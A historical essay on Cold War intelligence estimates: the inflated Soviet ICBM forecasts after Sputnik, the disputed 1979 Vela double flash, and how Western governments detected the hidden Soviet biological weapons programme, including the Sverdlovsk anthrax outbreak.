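The satellites provided evidence about only some parts of Soviet missiles. The CIA's *The Soviet ICBM Program*, finished in December 1957, estimated the size of the rockets from the satellite weights the Soviets had announced. To orbit the first satellite, which weighed 185 pounds, a rocket needed at least 100 tons of thrust in its first stage and 35 in its second. Used as a missile, the same rocket could carry a 2,000-pound warhead 3,800 to 4,500 nautical miles. The second satellite, launched on 3 November, weighed 1,120 pounds, which required either an extra stage or a much larger first stage. A missile with the larger first stage could fly 5,000 to 6,000 nautical miles, enough to reach every important American target from secure sites.

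The satellites showed much less about accuracy and nothing about production. A satellite can miss its intended orbit by an amount unacceptable for a missile meant to land within five nautical miles of its target. Analysts knew of only four launches from Tyuratam, two of them satellites. The Joint Staff's intelligence chief argued that the other two had been rehearsals for the satellite launches and that the ICBM tests had not yet begun.

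The forecast went far beyond this evidence. It predicted that the Soviet Union would have 10 prototype ICBMs between mid-1958 and mid-1959, enough factories and trained crews for 100 missiles one year after that, and 500 two or at most three years after the first ten. Even before Sputnik, analysts had admitted in a March 1957 review, the National Security Archive's *Post-Mortem on NIE 11-5-57*, that they could judge Soviet missile production only by what was feasible and reasonable.

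The CIA's *Soviet Capabilities in Guided Missiles and Space Vehicles* (1958), written in August 1958, reported that the Soviets had fired only four to six missiles over the full test range in a year, and that there was no direct evidence of production or deployment. It delayed the expected date for the first ten missiles to 1959 but still considered 500 possible by 1961 or 1962. A footnote explained that the numbers were arbitrary measures of capacity, not an estimate of what the Soviets wanted. In a re-examination that November, the CIA (1958) repeated that 10, 100 and 500 were arbitrary, and changed the expected date for the first ten to the second half of 1959. The figure of 500 still reached the White House. In *Memorandum From John Eisenhower to Goodpaster*, John Eisenhower told the president's staff secretary that the Soviets could have 500 ICBMs in 1962, or possibly 1961.

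In February 1960 the analysts tried to base their estimate on Soviet goals instead of the arbitrary figures. They calculated, according to the text published by the State Department as *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Attack Through Mid-1964* (1960), that the Soviets would need 400 to 500 missiles on launchers by mid-1961 to be very confident of crippling the American bomber bases. That would take a crash programme, and the analysts saw no sign of one, so they estimated 140 to 200. The Air Force thought the Soviets wanted "decisive military superiority" and expected 640 by mid-1963 and 880 a year later.

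| Date of estimate | Soviet ICBMs expected |
|---|---|
| December 1955 | First small unit in 1960–61 |
| December 1957 | 10 between mid-1958 and mid-1959, up to 500 two or three years later |
| August 1958 | 10 in 1959, up to 100 in 1960 and 500 in 1961 or 1962 |
| February 1960 | 35 on launchers in mid-1960, 140–200 in mid-1961, 350–450 in mid-1963 |
| August 1960 | 200, 400 or 700 launchers in mid-1963, depending on the agency |
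| June 1961 | 50–100 launchers in mid-1961 |
| September 1961 | 10–25 launchers now, 75–125 in mid-1963 |

The August 1960 figures came from three hypothetical Soviet programmes. According to the State Department's *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack Through Mid-1965*, the CIA's director preferred the programme with 400 launchers, the Air Force the one with 700, and the Army and Navy the one with 200. These preferences suited the services' budget interests, since a large Soviet missile force was an argument for more Air Force missiles and bombers, but that does not prove bad faith. Nobody had positively identified an operational launch site outside the test range. The Army's intelligence chief objected that his colleagues were dismissing the evidence as insufficient, when much of it indicated that the missiles were not there.

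By 1960 the "missile gap" was an issue in a close presidential election. The gap was between the missiles the United States planned to have and those the Soviets were expected to have, as the CIA's *What was the Missile Gap?* explains. The CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1968), a draft talking paper, conceded that the agency's estimates had contributed to the scare but denied that they had caused it. It blamed the scare on the effect that the Soviet successes of 1957 had on everyone, including the agency's own estimators. That is a fair account of the scare's origins, although the numbers came from the estimates.

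### Corona and the revised count

The U-2 took excellent photographs of places analysts already suspected, but counting a country's missiles requires searching much of its territory. Howard Stoertz, who had worked on the estimates, made this point in the American Archive of Public Broadcasting's *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Interview with Howard Stoertz, 1986*, and said that the United States could search the Soviet Union only after the change of administration in 1961. U-2 flights over Soviet territory had ended in May 1960, when the Soviets shot one down. That August, the United States recovered the first film from Corona, a photographic satellite that returned its film to Earth in a capsule. The early satellites were unreliable and could not photograph the ground through cloud, as the military writer John Gresham notes, so coverage grew slowly.

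In a memorandum published by the State Department, officials told the White House in the summer of 1961 that the current figure of 50 to 100 Soviet launchers was "probably too high". The formal revision, the State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961), followed on 21 September and put the Soviet force at 10 to 25 launchers. The February 1960 forecast for that summer had been about 6 to 20 times too high. The Air Force still dissented, but its own figure for mid-1961 was now about 50.

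The new photographs showed five confirmed or possible ICBM complexes. Analysts had suspected three of them but not the other two, and many other suspected sites turned out to be empty. Analysts could recognize a launch complex because it looked like the installations on the test ranges. Censors removed most of the passages on sources from the released estimate, but the CIA elsewhere credits aerial and satellite photography with the correction.

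A little arithmetic shows why coverage mattered so much. Suppose the Soviets had 160 launchers in complexes of eight, the size analysts assumed for the newer sites. That makes 20 complexes. If photographs cover a share *c* of the places where they might be, and the complexes are scattered independently of the coverage, then

chance of seeing none = (1 − c)²⁰

If the Soviet Union had 20 missile complexes, U-2 flights covering 5 per cent of the country would have a 36 per cent chance of missing them all, so finding nothing would be weak evidence against a large force. With 20 per cent coverage, the chance falls to about 1 per cent. The Army's complaint in 1960 was therefore sound in principle, but its weight depended on how much of the country the U-2 had covered. By September 1961 analysts believed they had good coverage of more than half the likely areas. At 50 per cent coverage, they should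 have seen about ten of the 20 complexes, with only about a 2 per cent chance of seeing five or fewer.

Analysts now thought that the first Soviet ICBM had been too cumbersome to deploy widely, and that around 1958 Soviet leaders had decided to build only a few and wait for a smaller successor. The rocket's size let it launch heavy satellites but made it impractical as a weapon. Sputnik's weight was therefore good evidence that the Soviets had a powerful rocket but gave little reason to expect that they would build hundreds.

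### Why the error went the other way

In 1949 American analysts expected the first Soviet bomb almost four years later than it came. A decade later they again had little evidence about a secret Soviet programme, and this time they predicted too many missiles too soon. Both times they relied on assumptions where they lacked evidence. Before 1949 they had assumed that the Soviets were short of uranium, despite the calcium shipments. After Sputnik they assumed that little would hold the Soviets back, and the absence of launch sites did not change their minds.

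British analysts had much the same raw information on Soviet missiles as the Americans. They produced more accurate ICBM estimates but did worse on medium-range missiles, which could reach Europe but not America. In February 1960 the Americans forecast 250 medium-range launchers by mid-1961, close to the 250 to 300 they estimated in September 1961 with much better evidence. Their assumption that the Soviets would build what they could held for medium-range missiles, which the Soviets had chosen to build in quantity, but not for the ICBM.

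Analysts also faced different questions in the two cases. One bomb was enough to make the Soviet Union a nuclear power, and Stalin plainly wanted it as soon as possible, so the earliest feasible date was a good guide to the real one. Feasibility sets only an upper limit on the size of a missile force, because leaders choose how many missiles to build, and the Soviet leaders stopped far below that limit. Analysts calculated reasonable limits in both cases, but their best guess in 1949 was years later than the earliest feasible date, and their best guess after Sputnik was too close to the largest feasible force.

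Soviet behaviour made both errors worse. Stalin hid his bomb, whereas Soviet leaders after Sputnik boasted of great missile strength they did not have. Analysts had a decent reason to take the boasts seriously. They had noted in December 1957 that such Soviet claims were usually based on real performance or assured capability, and Colonel White had missed the satellite by ignoring them. But Washington could check a promised satellite launch within months by seeing whether it happened, and it had no comparable way to check claims about missiles until Corona.

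## The double flash of 1979

The United States launched its first two Vela satellites in 1963 to detect nuclear tests in the atmosphere, which the Partial Test Ban Treaty prohibited that year. On 22 September 1979 a Vela satellite recorded a double flash of light, apparently from the far south of the Atlantic or Indian Ocean. President Jimmy Carter wrote about it in his diary the same day. Former officials who met in 2019 to review the case still disagreed about whether it had been a bomb.

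### Why a nuclear explosion flashes twice

Within a microsecond, a nuclear bomb turns into gas at about 10 million degrees. X-rays from the gas heat the surrounding air to about a million degrees, and a glowing fireball expands behind a shock front. The fireball brightens as it grows for a fraction of a millisecond, then dims as the effect of cooling outweighs that of growth. The shock front is now opaque and hides the hotter gas inside. As the front cools further, it becomes transparent, light from the interior escapes, and the brightness climbs to a second peak. The second pulse lasts about 100 times as long as the first and contains 99 per cent of the energy. Wright and De Geer write in their 2017 paper, *The 22 September 1979 Vela Incident*, that natural processes might match either the brightness or the timing of such a flash, but not both.

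From 1967, new Vela satellites carried pairs of Earth-facing light sensors called bhangmeters. Each used a silicon photodiode and began recording when the light was bright enough and rising fast enough. Lightning, cosmic particles and sunlight triggered them hundreds of thousands of times, so analysts relied on the shape of the recording to identify nuclear explosions.

A larger explosion takes longer to go through the same stages. Analysts can therefore work out its yield, the energy it releases, from the time of the dip between the pulses and the time of the second peak. In a computer model that Wright and De Geer use, going from 1 to 2 kilotons (thousands of tons of TNT) multiplies these times by about 1.3. Since 1.3 is roughly 2 to the power 0.38,

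time ∝ yield^0.38, and so yield ∝ time^2.6

A 10 per cent error in the timing changes the estimated yield by nearly 30 per cent. Distance makes the flash dimmer but does not change its timing, so analysts can estimate the yield without knowing where the explosion was.

### Alert 747

The satellite that recorded the flash, Vela 6911, had been in orbit since May 1969 and was more than two years past its design lifetime. Technicians from the Air Force Technical Applications Center (AFTAC), which ran the American nuclear test detection system, saw the signal during a routine readout in Florida. The light dipped at 5 milliseconds and peaked again at 53, which suggested a yield of 1.5 to 2 kilotons. Vela satellites had recorded 41 earlier double flashes, and later evidence had confirmed each as a nuclear explosion, according to the National Security Archive's *The Vela Incident* (2006).

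Alert 747, as it became known, differed from those 41 in one respect. The satellite's two bhangmeters sat about 30 centimetres apart, and one was more sensitive than the other. For a distant flash, a given reading on one should always correspond to the same reading on the other. During the first pulse, the pairs of readings matched those from 12 earlier explosions that Vela 6911 had recorded, but during the second pulse they did not. An object close to the satellite could cause such a mismatch, because it would be at a different angle from each sensor.

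### Looking for confirmation

No other satellite recorded the flash, but this is weak evidence against a nuclear test because the other satellites might have missed one. Two other Velas were working, and two early-warning satellites with light and infrared sensors covered part of the same area, but there were gaps in the coverage and cloud lay over much of the region. Garwin (2019), in *More from a Ruina-panel Member*, adds that officials placed the event in the South Atlantic because no other satellite had reported it. The lack of other detections therefore narrowed down where a test could have taken place.

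The lack of debris was a more serious problem. AFTAC carried out one of its largest air-sampling operations in years and CIA officers collected tree leaves in the region, but neither effort found any. The aircraft took several days to set out, which John Deutch, then under secretary of energy, later called "chillingly bad" handling. Jack Varona of the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) argued that a small explosion near the surface of the sea might not have left detectable debris. That is plausible, but debris had proved the Soviet test in 1949, and no other evidence was likely to be as convincing.

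Seismic records provided no confirmation either, but this was weak evidence against an explosion, because one in the air passes little energy to the ground. The National Security Agency searched its intercepted communications and found nothing relevant. Avner Cohen, a historian of Israel's nuclear programme, doubts that this means much, since very few people would have known about an Israeli test.

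In mid-November, New Zealand's Institute of Nuclear Sciences reported short-lived radioactive substances in rainwater. *New Evidence on 22 September 1979 Vela Event* (Burr and Cohen, 2016) traces what followed in diplomatic telegrams. Two days after the first telegram, the institute's director had considerable doubts. A visiting AFTAC colonel found that one sample was contaminated. On 23 November, the American embassy reported that the director had publicly said new measurements, including some on a larger sample of 150 litres, did not confirm the result.

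Sheep in Australia provided more durable evidence. A researcher at the University of Tennessee regularly tested thyroid glands from abroad for iodine-131, a fission product that mostly decays within weeks. He found it in sheep slaughtered near Melbourne that autumn, which had grazed where rain fell on 26 and 27 September. *The 22 September 1979 Vela Incident* (De Geer and Wright, 2018) concludes that this would be consistent with fallout from a small test in the southern Indian Ocean. Wolfgang Panofsky, a physicist on the White House panel that reviewed the case, had dismissed the finding because he thought the laboratory's detector was unshielded. De Geer and Wright reply, in a passage Garwin copied into his notes, that Panofsky had looked at the wrong detector and that the right one had four inches of lead around it. Another source of the iodine remains possible, and in December 1980 the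 DIA was still planning to check whether local industry or drug production could explain it.

The Arecibo radio telescope in Puerto Rico had also detected a ripple in the upper atmosphere moving north, an unusual direction. The DIA put the probability of such a coincidence at no more than 2 per cent. But investigators were searching many kinds of records, and if they checked 30 independent ones, each with a 2 per cent chance of showing something suspicious, the chance of at least one coincidence would be about 45 per cent (1 − 0.98³⁰). The Naval Research Laboratory also dismissed the ripple, although it favoured a nuclear test as the explanation for the flash.

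### The sound in the ocean

Frank Press, Carter's science adviser, asked the Naval Research Laboratory to find out where the signal had come from. Its director of research, Alan Berman, put about 30 scientists on the problem. They used underwater microphones that the armed forces had installed to track submarines and locate falling missile warheads. Sound travels through the sea at about 5,000 feet a second, so if one microphone is 1,000 nautical miles further from an explosion than another, it picks up the sound about 20 minutes later. The team used such differences to calculate that the source was near South Africa's Marion and Prince Edward islands, about 1,200 miles south-east of the mainland.

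In *The VELA Incident*, Berman (2019) recalls that every sensor with a clear path detected the sound and no sensor behind an undersea ridge did. If so, the sensors that detected nothing also supported his conclusion. But his report of about 300 pages is classified, so outsiders have had to reconstruct its findings from letters and memories.

Berman's memory is not wholly reliable. He says he thought he had a "smoking gun" when he learned that the flash had come ten minutes before sunrise at the islands' highest point. He was told that American and Soviet testers always fired at that moment. But the flash came at 3:53 a.m. local time, and De Geer and Wright put sunrise 2 hours and 24 minutes later. The mountain's height would account for only a few minutes of the difference. The evidence from the sound recordings doesn't depend on the flash's timing relative to sunrise, but the error is a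 good reason to want the original report.

The acoustic evidence did not convince the White House panel. According to Berman, its members pointed out that a CIA sensor that should have detected an explosion had not, and its chairman refused to believe that the sound could have bounced off the Antarctic shelf and up the Atlantic. Berman thinks they did not understand underwater sound. Garwin, a panel member who had chaired a presidential panel on antisubmarine warfare for 16 years, rejects the charge, but he says he would have loved to have the report's data. Berman claimed only that the preponderance of the evidence pointed to a test.

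### From two to one in favour to "probably not"

The CIA first consulted three outside scientists: Garwin, a designer of the hydrogen bomb; Harold Agnew, a former director of Los Alamos; and Stephen Lukasik, a former director of ARPA. They found the signals consistent with a nuclear explosion, though less "self-consistent" than usual. Garwin thought it was too soon to say, but his hosts told him they had to give the president something, so he offered odds of two to one in favour of a test. In a letter of 18 October he repeated the odds and suggested that a larger group of "skeptical critical experts" should examine whether natural events could have produced the data.

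The story leaked on 25 October. Around the same time, Press appointed eight scientists from outside the government under his friend Jack Ruina, an electrical engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Richard Muller, the youngest member, recalls that at first they all thought the flash was a test. One member told a journalist that the odds began at four to one in favour of a test and ended at four to one against. A shift that large requires evidence 16 times more likely without a test than with one. If a real test had a one-in-four chance of leaving no better confirmation than investigators had found, the lack of confirmation would account for a factor of four, and the flaws in the signal would have to account for the other factor of four.

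In January 1980 the panel said it could not determine what had caused the signal. In May it concluded that the signal was "probably not from a nuclear explosion". When Press (1980) sent the report to Stansfield Turner, the CIA's director, he gave three reasons in *Possible South Atlantic Nuclear Explosion*: the lack of persuasive corroboration, the earlier non-nuclear signals that partly resembled explosions, and the mismatch between the sensors. He added that if the Vela system had failed, it had "failed safe", since it had given a false alarm instead of missing a test. He wanted agencies to keep their detection thresholds low enough to get occasional false alarms. That was good advice, but the reassurance held only if the panel was right. If there had been a test, the satellite had worked and the White House had dismissed a correct warning.

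Many government specialists rejected the verdict. Turner's Nuclear Intelligence Panel had studied the data in February, and its chairman, Donald Kerr, later said, "We had no doubt it was a bomb." Scientists at the Los Alamos and Sandia weapons laboratories also thought a nuclear test was the more likely explanation. In June Varona called the Ruina report a "whitewash, due to political considerations", and the DIA published a rebuttal. Press had expected the dispute to continue and noted that the laboratories had no physical explanation for the discrepancies in the signal.

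Carter's diary shows him moving in the opposite direction from his panel. On the day of the flash he listed three possibilities: South Africa, Israel using a ship, "or nothing". On 27 February 1980 he wrote of a "growing belief among our scientists" that Israel had tested a bomb. Berman believes Carter meant the Naval Research Laboratory's scientists, but Carter may equally have meant Kerr's panel, which had met two weeks earlier.

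### What a test would have cost

Carter had brokered a peace treaty between Egypt and Israel six months before the flash. Confirmation of an Israeli test could have undone the treaty, and American law would have required sanctions against Israel. The United States was trying to bring South Africa into the Non-Proliferation Treaty and needed its cooperation in talks over Rhodesia and Namibia. Officials also worried that the public would doubt whether anyone could verify a complete ban on nuclear tests.

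Officials at first suspected South Africa, which had been preparing a test site in the Kalahari Desert in 1977. John Despres, then the CIA's national intelligence officer for nonproliferation, later thought that South Africa had too little enriched uranium and that an Israeli test with South African logistical help was more likely. In February 1980 CBS reported that Israel had tested a bomb with South African help, and an Israeli missile engineer visiting MIT hinted the same to Ruina. Officials in Washington dismissed both stories. Neither government has confirmed a test, and Cohen and Burr concede in *Revisiting the 1979 VELA Mystery* that such hearsay does not meet the standards of historical knowledge.

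Doubt about the cause of the flash made it easier for the United States to keep pursuing a nuclear agreement with South Africa. Officials at a White House meeting on 9 January 1980 agreed that "we don't know what happened" and that policy should proceed accordingly. Three days later the State Department told its diplomats to try again for an agreement.

### The meteoroid and its critics

The Vela satellites had recorded about a hundred signals that nobody could explain, known as the zoo. The Ruina panel thought that alert 747 belonged with them and proposed that a small meteoroid had hit the satellite and knocked off a spray of particles. The fastest particles would have entered the sensors' view first and reflected a short burst of sunlight, and a slower mass of debris would then have produced the longer pulse. Because the debris was nearby, the two sensors' readings would have differed.

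This explains the mismatch, but nobody worked it out in detail. Wright and De Geer argue that the satellite's shape makes it unlikely. Of its 26 faces, 24 carried solar panels, and only the six next to the sensors could have sent debris quickly into their view. Most of the material knocked off a brittle panel flies straight out from its surface, and so away from the sensors' view. There is also no obvious reason why hundreds or thousands of particles should arrive in two separate groups.

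Some of the statistics against the meteoroid explanation are less persuasive than they look, because they are for simpler scenarios than the cloud of debris the panel proposed. Contractors calculated that two meteoroids would produce such a signal once in a billion years, and the DIA put the probability for a single meteoroid below one in 100 billion.

Wright and De Geer also seem to make an arithmetical mistake. In a sample of 83 zoo signals, 39 were below a brightness limit set slightly above alert 747's, and 3 lasted longer than 100 milliseconds. If the two properties are independent, the chance that a zoo signal has both is

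39/83 × 3/83 ≈ 0.017

They conclude that this combination should occur once in 5,000 signals, but 0.017 is about one in 59. A zoo of 83 signals should contain one or two with both properties, so the combination is not remarkable.

Their comparison of the signals' shapes is stronger. No known zoo signal had a first pulse that looked like a nuclear explosion's on both sensors. Muller said at the 2019 meeting that double humps had turned out to be common. De Geer replied that there had been only about a hundred unexplained signals, and that none had a true nuclear double pulse.

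If there was a test, something else must explain the mismatch. Bhangmeters normally subtracted background light, such as sunlight reflected from the Earth, but stopped once a flash triggered them. Changes in the background as the satellite turned then added to the signal. This usually became noticeable after about 100 milliseconds, too late to affect alert 747's second peak. In tests after the alert, however, the more sensitive sensor on Vela 6911 showed the effect after 10 to 20 milliseconds, and once after only 2.

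The panel considered this background effect and judged it unlikely to be the cause. But it did not mention in its report that Vela 6911 had lost the second half of every recording from July 1972 to March 1978 because of a memory fault. After the fault cleared, the satellite detected one confirmed explosion, which was too weak to trigger the less sensitive sensor. The panel was therefore comparing alert 747 with explosions from at least seven years earlier, and had no recent example of how the ageing sensors recorded a second pulse.

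The nuclear explanation also leaves something unexplained. Alert 747's first pulse rose more slowly than that of a French test, which government modellers attributed to a large mass around the bomb, perhaps a barge. Yet in one simulation with 100 tons of sea water around the bomb, the first pulse disappeared. Wright and De Geer accept that they cannot rule out a freak zoo signal. Still, the optical evidence favours a test, because the background disturbance their explanation requires did occur on the same satellite, whereas nobody has shown that debris could produce the two recorded curves.

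### Who judged, and what they were asked

| Group | Task | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| CIA's three scientists, October 1979 | Judge the satellite data | Consistent with a nuclear explosion |
| Intelligence agencies, December 1979 | Assume an explosion and explain it | Mainly secret tests by South Africa, Israel or both |
| Ruina panel, May 1980 | Look for natural causes or a malfunction, and review data that might confirm a test | Probably not an explosion |
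| Naval Research Laboratory, June 1980 | Find where the signal came from | Near Marion and Prince Edward islands |

These answers partly reflect what each study was asked to do. The US Director of Central Intelligence's *The 22 September 1979 Event* (1979) assumed a nuclear test because the National Security Council asked it to, so it should not be counted as a finding that there was one. A request to locate a source likewise assumes that there was one on Earth. The Ruina panel's official task was more balanced, but Alden Mullins, a weapons-laboratory analyst, recalls Ruina telling him in 1985 that his job was to see if there was "any other explanation than a nuclear explosion". Muller says this remark did not reflect the views of the rest of the panel.

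The administration had an obvious interest in leaving the cause of the flash in doubt. The laboratories had an interest too, since some of the dissenters worked on the detection equipment and would naturally want it to be reliable. Garwin insists that he and the colleagues he knew well would have resigned rather than slant their findings, and no direct evidence shows that anyone pressed them to. Despres thinks pressure was unnecessary because acting against Israel or South Africa would have required much stronger proof than the intelligence could supply, so an honest finding that the case was unproven suited the administration well enough.

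Mullins asked Ruina why the panel had not listed the possible explanations with probabilities adding up to one. Such a list would have shown how much the panel's "probably not" depended on its confidence in the meteoroid explanation, which Ruina himself reportedly thought unlikely. Officials could then have required a high probability of a nuclear test before imposing sanctions, and a much lower one before ordering more sampling flights and re-examining the sound recordings.

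The groups also needed to see the same evidence. The Naval Research Laboratory finished its report a month after the panel finished its own. Berman's team briefed the panel again that December, but Garwin missed the session and never saw the laboratory's full report. He wrote in 2019 that if he could read it, he "might well recognize" the event as a nuclear explosion. By 2020 the Navy seemed to have found the report and had begun reviewing it for release. Researchers were still looking for the panel's 1981 supplementary report, which covered the sheep and the laboratory's further work on the sound.

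## The Soviet biological weapons programme, hidden until 1989

Biological weapons work has no signature comparable to the double flash of a nuclear explosion, because a laboratory that develops such weapons looks much like one that develops vaccines. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, the Soviet programme was by far the largest ever undertaken. Much of it took place in nominally civilian institutes. Western governments had long been suspicious, but they learned the programme's scale only after the director of one institute defected to Britain in October 1989.

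### Weapons work in civilian institutes

The Biological Weapons Convention, signed in 1972 and in force from 1975, bans the development and production of biological weapons but allows work with dangerous microbes for protective or peaceful purposes. Britain's draft had also banned research and provided for verification. American and Soviet negotiators removed both provisions, according to a University of Maryland (2013) presentation on the programme's history. When it ratified the treaty in 1975, the Soviet Union declared that it had no biological weapons.

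The Soviet Union was expanding a military biological weapons programme that dated from 1928. In 1971 four scientists told the Communist Party's Central Committee that genetic research could achieve what older methods had not. They seem mainly to have wanted money for molecular genetics. The leadership approved a new programme in 1972. *Nuclear blindness* (Christopher Davis, 1999) dates the creation of Biopreparat, the organization that ran the civilian institutes, to 1973 and 1974. At its height Biopreparat had 52 sites and probably at least 50,000 employees, and the defence ministry's own biological facilities probably employed another 15,000. Civilian work never made up much more than 15 per cent of the activity at any Biopreparat site.

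Biopreparat's employees heard different cover stories depending on their clearance. Those with the least clearance heard that their institute did civilian research, and those with more heard that it worked on defence against biological weapons. Only those with the highest clearance learned officially that the work was for attack. At one institute, 30 of 4,200 employees had that clearance. If the proportion was the same throughout Biopreparat, fewer than 400 of its 50,000 people would have known officially. Many others must have guessed. Igor Domaradski, who headed Biopreparat's research council, said that only a child could have failed to understand what the work was for.

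The cover story that the work was defensive was also useful abroad. The treaty allowed defensive work, so a defector who believed the story would have described a legal programme.

Davis writes that the Soviet Union did not believe the United States had abandoned its biological weapons in 1969. American agencies had encouraged this suspicion by feeding Soviet intelligence false information until mid-1971, including a claim that a secret American programme continued. The University of Maryland presentation calls this "inconceivably stupid". But the deception may have made no difference, since no available Politburo document mentions it and no informant had heard of it.

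### What imagery and procurement could not settle

Meselson (1988), in *The Biological Weapons Convention and the Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979*, notes that the American press had reported on suspect facilities in several Soviet cities before 1979. But a satellite photograph of a guarded laboratory could not show why scientists were growing bacteria inside it. A vaccine institute also needs dangerous microbes and has good reason to keep people away from them. If a photograph is about as likely under either explanation, its likelihood ratio is close to 1 and it barely changes the odds that the laboratory is making weapons.

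Equipment purchases were ambiguous for the same reason. Iraq, for example, equipped a biological weapons factory in 1988 partly from nominally civilian facilities such as vaccine plants. The Soviet Union could also get equipment from its allies, including some of its largest production vessels from East Germany, so Western export records would have missed those orders.

Western governments also had few people looking for the programme. After 1969, they closed intelligence desks, cut budgets and lost specialists to transfers and retirement. Davis blames a belief that only nuclear weapons mattered, and recalls that a senior British official called the biological threat "nebulous" in 1979.

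### Anthrax in Sverdlovsk

In April and May 1979, anthrax, mainly a disease of livestock, killed at least 66 people in Sverdlovsk, a city in the Urals closed to foreigners. By October the CIA was reporting rumours, including an émigré's account of 40 to 60 deaths after an accident at a biological warfare institute. Declassified papers in *U.S. Intelligence on the Deadliest Modern Outbreak* (Wampler and Blanton, 2001) show that the agency judged the evidence insufficient. A Russian-language publication in Frankfurt printed more details early in 1980.

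Analysts then went back to satellite images and intercepted signals from the previous spring. They found signs of a visit by the defence minister, and of roadblocks and decontamination trucks around Compound 19, a military site in the city. As with the faint sounds of the 1949 bomb test, they found the evidence once they knew when and where to look.

The State Department's *Intelligence Community Assessment of Disease Outbreak in Sverdlovsk* gives the agencies' conclusions in March 1980, about eleven months after the outbreak. They judged that an accident at the military facility had caused the outbreak, and that there was a "high probability" of an active weapons programme there. The State Department dissented in part, accepting that the accident involved weapons stocks but not that this proved current production.

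The Soviet government, when asked for an explanation that month, replied that people had eaten infected meat sold in violation of veterinary rules. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist and longtime supporter of a ban on biological weapons, reviewed the intelligence for the CIA in 1980 and doubted the American explanation. Much of that explanation relied on second-hand reports from Soviet doctors, and an American professor who had been living in Sverdlovsk had noticed nothing unusual. Anthrax was also common among animals in the region, with 35 recorded outbreaks between 1956 and 1968.

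In 1986 Meselson met doctors in Moscow who had dealt with the epidemic. In April 1988 three Soviet doctors presented their account in the United States and showed autopsy photographs of intestinal damage. Meselson called the account "plausible and consistent" with earlier outbreaks. The American government had meanwhile lost credibility with many scientists by accusing the Soviet Union of supplying toxins, known as "yellow rain", for use in Southeast Asia. Investigators, including Meselson, found that charge unsubstantiated.

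The Soviet doctors' own figures cast doubt on the meat story. In *Soviet Explanations of 1979 Anthrax Outbreak*, a memorandum to the CIA's deputy director, Einsel (1988) pointed out that two-thirds of the victims were male, nearly all were adults, and no household had more than one case. Families usually share their meat, so an accident that exposed people at work fitted better. Soviet officials replied that more men fell ill because the head of the household got the largest portion. The doctors also reported 79 intestinal cases in one city, whereas the whole country normally had about 17 a year.

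| Source | Explanation | Victims |
|---|---|---|
| Émigré account, October 1979 | Accident at a biological warfare institute | 40–60 deaths |
| Defense Intelligence Agency, 1986 | Airborne release after a probable explosion | Hundreds of deaths, perhaps 1,000 or more cases |
| Soviet doctors, 1988 | Tainted meat | 96 cases, 64 deaths |
| Study in *Science*, 1994 | Airborne release from Compound 19 | 66 deaths and 11 survivors traced |

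The émigré's rumour was more accurate than either the Soviet doctors' account or the Defense Intelligence Agency's. The doctors reported nearly the right number of deaths but gave the wrong cause. The agency identified the cause correctly but greatly exaggerated the number of victims, which made its account easier to doubt.

### The map of victims

Boris Yeltsin was the Communist Party chief of the Sverdlovsk region in 1979. As president of Russia, he told President George Bush privately in February 1992 that an accident at a biological weapons site had caused the outbreak. That May he told a newspaper that the KGB, the Soviet security service, had "admitted that our military developments were the cause". He gave no details, and the chairman of his disarmament committee then expressed doubt.

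Meselson was finally allowed to investigate in Sverdlovsk in June 1992, and he returned in August 1993. The KGB had confiscated the hospital records, so Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues rebuilt the list of cases from other sources for *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (1994). They used a government list of 68 dead, drawn up to compensate families, and notes that pathologists had kept on 42 autopsies. They also read gravestones and interviewed survivors, along with relatives and friends of 43 of the dead.

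They then mapped where 66 of the patients had probably been during the day in the first week of April. Of these, 57 were in a narrow strip about 4 kilometres long, running from Compound 19 to the southern edge of the city. Three of the others lived in the strip. Further along the same line, sheep and cattle had died of anthrax in six villages, up to 50 kilometres away.

The date came from five victims who neither lived nor regularly worked in the area but had attended military reserve classes that began on Monday 2 April at a base next to Compound 19. Weather records from the city's airport, archived in Colorado, showed that the wind blew along the strip for most of that day but seldom did so for the rest of the month. The first people and animals fell ill two to three days later.

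The match with the wind would be modest evidence alone, because the wind came from a sector 30 degrees wide and a line of cases pointing in a random direction would fit it about one time in twelve. But tainted meat also doesn't explain why the cases followed people's workplaces, why the line of cases started at a military laboratory, or why visiting reservists were among those infected. The study also answered an old objection that cases had kept appearing for too long after a single release. Animal experiments had shown that the disease can take weeks to develop after someone inhales the spores.

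Meselson had been too generous to the Soviet account. It was defensible to call it plausible and ask for more evidence, as he did in 1988, but in 1989 he told a Senate hearing that the evidence supported it. But he kept asking to visit the city, and the visits produced better public evidence than the American government had offered in 13 years.

In 1998, the Russian general Valentin Yevstigneyev still denied a military release. He claimed that nobody at the base had fallen ill but that people 50 kilometres away had. However, the list of the dead includes five residents of Compound 19, and villagers that far away told the researchers that only animals had been infected.

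The map proved that there had been a leak, but it could not show what the laboratory had been doing. Meselson and colleagues estimated a release small enough to have come from defensive research, while American weapons experts insisted that it must have been far larger. Evidence of the laboratory's purpose had to come from people who had worked in the programme, who later said that maintenance staff at an anthrax production plant had failed to replace a filter.

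### Pasechnik and the visits of 1991

Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected in late October 1989. He told the British about Biopreparat's size, its civilian cover and its work on genetically engineered microbes, and they passed this on to the Americans. Earlier suspicions had centred on military sites such as Compound 19, but Pasechnik described a second, larger system built since the treaty. Davis writes that technical experts did not persuade Western governments that the programme was real and important until 1989–1991.

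On 14 May 1990, six and a half months after Pasechnik's defection, the American and British ambassadors in Moscow delivered a joint protest. They did so privately because their governments did not want to weaken the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, while Germany was reuniting and his power at home was fading. The British press did not name Pasechnik until 1993, in an article in The Spectator.

*Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990* (Hoffman, 2010) includes internal Soviet papers that show how the Kremlin reacted. The day after the protest, Lev Zaikov, who oversaw the defence industry, sent Gorbachev a memorandum about the programme that left out or distorted much of its history. In August the foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, met his American counterpart with talking points that included "We have no biological weapons".

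A joint British and American team secretly made the first visit to Biopreparat facilities in January 1991. Their hosts kept to the cover story and admitted nothing. The visitors found no single piece of proof, but they left suspecting even more strongly that a huge weapons programme existed. They knew from Pasechnik's information which institutes to see and what to ask about, which they could not have learned from a photograph of the buildings.

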